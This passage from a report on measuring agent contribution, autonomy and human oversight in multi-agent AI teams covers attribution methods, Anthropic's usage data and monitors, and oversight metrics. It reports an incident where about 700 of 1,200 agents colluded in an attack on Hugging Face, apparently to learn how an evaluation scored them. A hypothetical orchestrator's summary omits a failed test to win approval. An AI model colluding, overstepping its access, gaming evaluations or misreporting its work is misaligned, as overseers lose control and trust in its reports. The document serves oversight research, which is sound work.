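| A model's overall judgment | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

The method used 85.7 per cent fewer calls than scoring every subset. With four agents the reduction rose to 93.3 per cent, but the correlation fell to 0.665. Jiang and colleagues designed this test so that the agents did not affect one another, in which case their measure should equal the ordinary Shapley value. The test therefore provides little evidence about teams whose members react to one another's messages.

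A second test used four workflows of five agents each, for tasks such as summarising meetings and applying legal rules. Jiang and colleagues inserted false information into one agent's work at a time and measured how far the team's score fell. Agents with higher calculated contributions generally caused larger falls. The average rank correlation between contribution and fall was 0.87 for moderate and severe errors, 0.61 for mild ones and 0.81 when an agent was absent. These correlations are limited evidence because each workflow has only five agents to rank, one of which just passes text on.

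The method relies on a language model to judge which statements supported which, so Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of these links by experiment. They reran the agent that wrote the later statement, with and without the supporting information. The statement appeared in about 96 per cent of reruns with that information and 2 per cent without it, and 149 of the links passed their test. This is good evidence that most of the links are causal, but not that the method finds every link. Models that identified very different links still ranked the agents similarly, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96.

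### Intervening in a learned model of the team

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) replaces the rerun with a simulation. It builds a causal model of how agents' actions affect one another and the outcome. To measure one agent's effect, it substitutes a baseline policy for that agent's behaviour and uses the model to simulate how the others would respond. It then estimates Shapley values by sampling.

Replacing an orchestrator with a baseline would work better than removing it, because the workers would still receive instructions. If the baseline gave every worker a standard brief, the comparison would estimate how much the orchestrator's decisions improved on that baseline. The credit would then depend on the choice of baseline.

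It would also depend on the model, because a simulated intervention shows what would happen in the real team only if the model predicts the agents' responses correctly. Weinberg tested MACIE in four scenarios with reinforcement learning agents, not language models. Predicting how a language model will respond to any message another agent might write is likely to be much harder than predicting how those agents respond. MACIE took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset. Weinberg supports the claim of accurate attribution with a standard deviation below 0.05, which suggests that the estimates are stable but doesn't show that they are correct.

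### Where a committee's transcript first diverges

Repeating a run exactly removes chance differences between runs. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, did this with a committee of five agents choosing among three health insurance systems over 20 rounds. The agents always produced the most likely next token, and all 1,280 replays without an intervention matched the original text.

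The researchers then altered the model's internal state at a single token and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. They compared places where the two most likely tokens were almost tied with places where one was far more likely than the other. The text changed in 11.8 per cent of 5,120 trials at near-ties and in none of 2,560 trials at the other places. Some of the alterations were as large as the internal state. Without the two largest sizes, the text changed in 3.7 per cent of trials at near-ties and in none at the other places.

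The committee continued its run after 15 of the changes at near-ties. The wording stayed different from the original in all 15, and the final decision changed in three. Sixteen continuations without a change reproduced the original exactly, so the changes must have caused the three new decisions. This is stronger evidence about a particular run than an average over noisy replays.

However, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai chose which changes to follow, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a small change alters a decision. They also altered a model's internal state, not an agent's reasons or role. The difference began with the agent whose wording changed first, but that agent did not necessarily have more influence than the other four. A change at another agent's near-tie might have had the same effect.

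### Why contribution is not authority

Credit measures how much an agent affects a score, not what it has the authority to decide. The checkout team's coding program has no part in the release decision, but it may deserve most of the credit for a page that works.

An agent with a low calculated contribution can also have a large effect on the result. Jiang and colleagues built a workflow in which several specialists worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent added little information, so its calculated contribution was low. But when the researchers disrupted it, the score fell sharply, because everything the specialists produced had to pass through it. A company that restricted only the agents with the highest contributions would leave this agent unrestricted.

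A reviewer with a veto may contribute nothing. Suppose the retailer makes the model reviewer's approval compulsory, and the reviewer approves every change. If the experimenter removes the reviewer and waives the approval rule, the same changes go live and the reviewer gets no credit. If the rule stays, nothing goes live and the reviewer gets credit for every successful release. The reviewer's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference in credit comes entirely from how the experimenter handles its absence.

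Replay can separate the two quantities if the experimenter chooses the right intervention. Shah's software can either have a model make its choice again or force it to take a particular action. This reviewer would approve again if asked to repeat its choice, so its judgment adds nothing to the score. Forcing it to refuse would keep the change offline, which shows that the reviewer has a veto.

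## Records of agent systems in use

Records of systems in use can show how often people leave choices to agents in ordinary work, whereas replaying a run shows only what one agent's choice could have changed. In 2026, outsiders gained access to statistics on how customers use agents, one company's ratings of how much of its research its models do, and an inquiry into a serious incident.

### Anthropic's study of its customers

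Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session. From the API, it sampled 998,481 tool calls and judged each in isolation, because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session.

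To protect customers' privacy, the researchers did not inspect the conversations. Claude classified the sessions and tool calls and grouped similar ones into clusters. The software then dropped any cluster that came from too few calls or customers, so a kind of team that only a few customers use would not appear.

The cluster closest to the checkout team's work was deploying fixes to live web applications. It averaged 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk on scales from 1 to 10. Anthropic considers these scores more meaningful as comparisons between actions than as absolute measurements. They also depend on what Claude could see around a single call. If the orchestrator submitted a change and the engineer approved it later on another platform, the call might look more autonomous than the release was.

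Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has fallen somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests that rapid growth in users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the fall.

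The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The first inference is reasonable, but the curve would also be smooth if users switched to a new model at different times. Anthropic cites its own staff's use of Claude Code as evidence for the second. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 and the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

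### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions.

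Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The most active users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day.

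When a user must approve each action, the agent cannot act without them. With automatic approval, the user can still stop the agent, but only if they notice the problem in time. The checkout engineer could interrupt the coding program halfway through a long job, but would have little chance of stopping a release that goes live within seconds of the model reviewer's approval.

Some interruptions do not overrule the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent. The 9 per cent rate therefore probably overstates how often experienced users reject an agent's decisions.

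Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, in which case the user decided among options that Claude had selected. Another 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval or confirmation.

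On the public API, 73 per cent of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because, in its checks, Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. However, Anthropic also says that customers may review an agent's work later, outside the data it can observe, so the figures are upper bounds only on the involvement visible in the calls.

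### What a long turn hides inside a team

In a study of AI agents, Anthropic notes that some multi-agent systems now operate for hours, and it lists messaging other agents as an action an agent can take. But the study's main text gives no separate figures for sub-agents. It mentions them as a reason turns may become shorter, since they let more work happen at once.

Suppose the checkout orchestrator has four jobs that each take 15 minutes. The turn lasts an hour if it does them itself, one after another, and little more than 15 minutes if it gives them to four workers at once. Measured by turn length, the second arrangement looks about a quarter as autonomous, although the manager has handed over the same work and more agents are acting without a person.

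Turn length also cannot distinguish between teams that divide their decisions differently. Suppose three teams each work for 45 minutes without contacting the manager:

- In the first, the orchestrator assigns every part and sends back code that it considers poor.
- In the second, two coding programs agree on a design between themselves, and the orchestrator only passes on the result.
- In the third, a model reviewer must approve each piece of code, which takes up 15 of the 45 minutes.

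The usage data would show one 45-minute turn for each team. The third team would have finished in 30 minutes without its reviewer, so adding a check on the agents made the team look more autonomous. Turn length, like neglect time in the fan-out formula, measures how long agents go without attention, not what each agent is allowed to decide.

An analyst would need the trace of the turn, with the name of the agent that proposed, approved or rejected each step, to see how the agents divided their decisions. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but even millions of sessions would not show this division unless the analysis separated the agents within each session. Customers who build their own systems on the API are better placed to keep such records, because Anthropic cannot reliably tell which calls belong together.

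### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed to measure how much AI research is done by AI, how well agents' actions are overseen, and how a company allocates its computing power. The first measurement is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers Anthropic's own research and development.

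Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Levels AL1 and AL2 fall between the first two rows of the table.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct the AI closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, starting from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
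| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | Nothing |

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the measured work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at "collaborates" or above in August, so at least 64 per cent was at "collaborates" itself. None of the measured work reached AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

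An agent can lead a task in this sense without having authority over its result. A person still writes the prompt and supervises, and the level does not specify who may put the finished work into use. When the retailer added the model reviewer, its agents gained the power to change the live site without a person's approval, but their work would probably have stayed at AL4 because the manager still asked for each fix.

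The index also treats Claude as a single participant, so it would count a task as led by Claude whether one agent completed it or an orchestrator divided it among 50 workers. Readers cannot tell from the figure of 30,000 agents how many worked in teams, or how many could act without another agent's agreement.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. A model might rate other models' work too highly, but a constant bias would not easily explain the rise. If the same model had rated both months the same way and had often mistaken collaboration for leadership, the February figure should also have been well above 1 per cent. A change in the records is harder to rule out. For example, if agents began to write more of the project updates, a rater could conclude that they were doing more of the work. Asking people to rate a random sample of tasks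 from both months, without telling them the model's ratings, would test for this.

### How Anthropic monitors its agents

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists coverage, latency and escalation rate as the three parts of Anthropic's second measurement. For a company's agents, these would measure how much of their activity a monitor examines, how quickly it does so, and how often it refers a case for further review.

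According to Mint, every action on the platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

If no agent can act without the monitor's agreement, the monitor works like a compulsory reviewer. People directly exercise very little of this control because they see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. They may still influence the rest by setting the monitor's rules.

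A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of the harmful actions. Comparing rates between companies does not show which explanation is right. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing agent refused seven of 10,000 actions, about 33 times the rate at Anthropic. The agents, their tasks and the reviewers' standards all differed, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

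### Outside assessments of Anthropic's research

Outsiders have examined a related question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In April 2026, before Anthropic published the index, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a claim that the company's Mythos model had made staff four times as productive. Its author guessed, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up labour by a factor of about 1.55, and expected well-informed Anthropic employees to put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, what a company publishes about its own productivity may differ greatly from what its best-informed employees believe.

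METR's researchers had much better access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed staff and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the main finding as that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. A commentary by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes the estimate as uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little human help.)

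Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

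METR's findings make it more plausible that Claude does a large share of the research. But they do not confirm the figure of 26 per cent, because AI could double the speed of research either by leading a quarter of the tasks or by helping people with nearly all of them. No outside body appears to have published a check of the ratings themselves. That may change, since Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and have them monitor measurements such as the index.

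### Measuring human oversight

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI in their research. They define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their main concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it receives. Six of the metrics could also work for the checkout team, although an AI company's research is a much larger operation.

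| Metric | What a research company would record | A version for the checkout team |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take with each level of human approval, including none | Each member's permissions and the number of approvals a release needs |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed options, supplied analysis or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged | The same questions about each major release, with the agent's name |
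| Researchers' time | How people divide their time, including time spent directing AI and reviewing its output | How long the engineer spends on each proposal |
| Effectiveness of oversight | How many AI outputs have defects, by the kind of review they received | Faults in the releases that each reviewer approved |
| Tests of oversight | How often oversight catches an AI that researchers have told to subvert the work | How often each reviewer refuses a change with a planted fault |
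| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine the research, and their severity | Attempts by any agent to get round the release rule |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with permission lists, the survey of high-stakes decisions and time tracking. The retailer could compile a permission list from its existing settings. The list alone would not be enough, because an auditor would still have to work out the permitted coalitions.

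The survey would also record persuasion, which permissions don't show. If the engineer adopted the orchestrator's recommendation unchanged in 19 of 20 releases, the orchestrator might be steering the engineer or might just usually be right. Chan and colleagues warn that survey answers would be subjective and that staff could have reasons to understate the role of AI.

Time records would help interpret those answers, since an engineer who spends ten seconds on each proposal is unlikely to have checked it. They can also show whether review keeps up with the agents' output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. If the retailer's agents submitted three times as many changes and the engineer worked the same hours, the engineer could spend only a third as much time on each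 change. However, Chan and colleagues note that time records cannot measure how hard a person is thinking.

Defect rates are closer to what the retailer needs to know, but they require a fair comparison. Suppose the model reviewer approved 300 releases and 12 had faults (4 per cent), while the engineer approved 100 and five had faults (5 per cent). The engineer may not be the worse reviewer, because the model reviewer might have reached most of the simple changes first. The retailer could assign changes to the reviewers at random for a month, but detecting a difference of one percentage point would require many more than 100 releases per reviewer.

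Most of the proposed metrics treat AI as one party and people as the other, which suits Chan and colleagues' purpose. For a team of agents, the retailer would have to record which agent was involved each time. Otherwise, a fault would appear as a defect in AI output whether the orchestrator gave a vague instruction or the coding program ignored a clear one.

### What an incident inquiry adds

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had communicated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of the company Hugging Face. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly to be about finding out how an evaluation scored the agents. The investigators could establish that agents had exchanged information and acted towards a common end, but the number of participants does not show whether they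 decided jointly, most followed a few, or many came to the same conclusion separately. Messages and actions are good evidence of who communicated and what happened. The agents' stated reasons are weaker evidence because, as Chan and colleagues point out, models can produce misleading explanations or invent them afterwards.

Unlike usage statistics, an inquiry can examine the order of events. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the model reviewer has in effect replaced the engineer. Usage data might show that the engineer's share of approvals fell from 100 to 15 per cent after the model reviewer joined. A model's ratings of the team's work might put most of it at "leads", but that would not help, because the agents could do most of the work under either reviewer. An inquiry into the double charging could compare the orchestrator's summary with the test results and find that the summary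 left out a failed payment test. The reviewer would then have given the approval, but the orchestrator would have done much to bring it about.

The sources also differ in how much their figures depend on judgment. Software can directly log an approval, an interruption or the length of a turn. It takes judgment to classify whether a person was meaningfully involved, whether a task succeeded and whether Claude led it, and in Anthropic's figures a model made these classifications. An investigator can check such judgments closely for a single incident, but not for a million tool calls.

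Inquiries usually begin because something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often agents behave in a particular way. In one incident, about 700 of 1,200 agents joined the same effort, but this does not mean that 58 per cent of agents would do so elsewhere. Many of them may have joined because others already had, in which case the incident is closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of separate agents.
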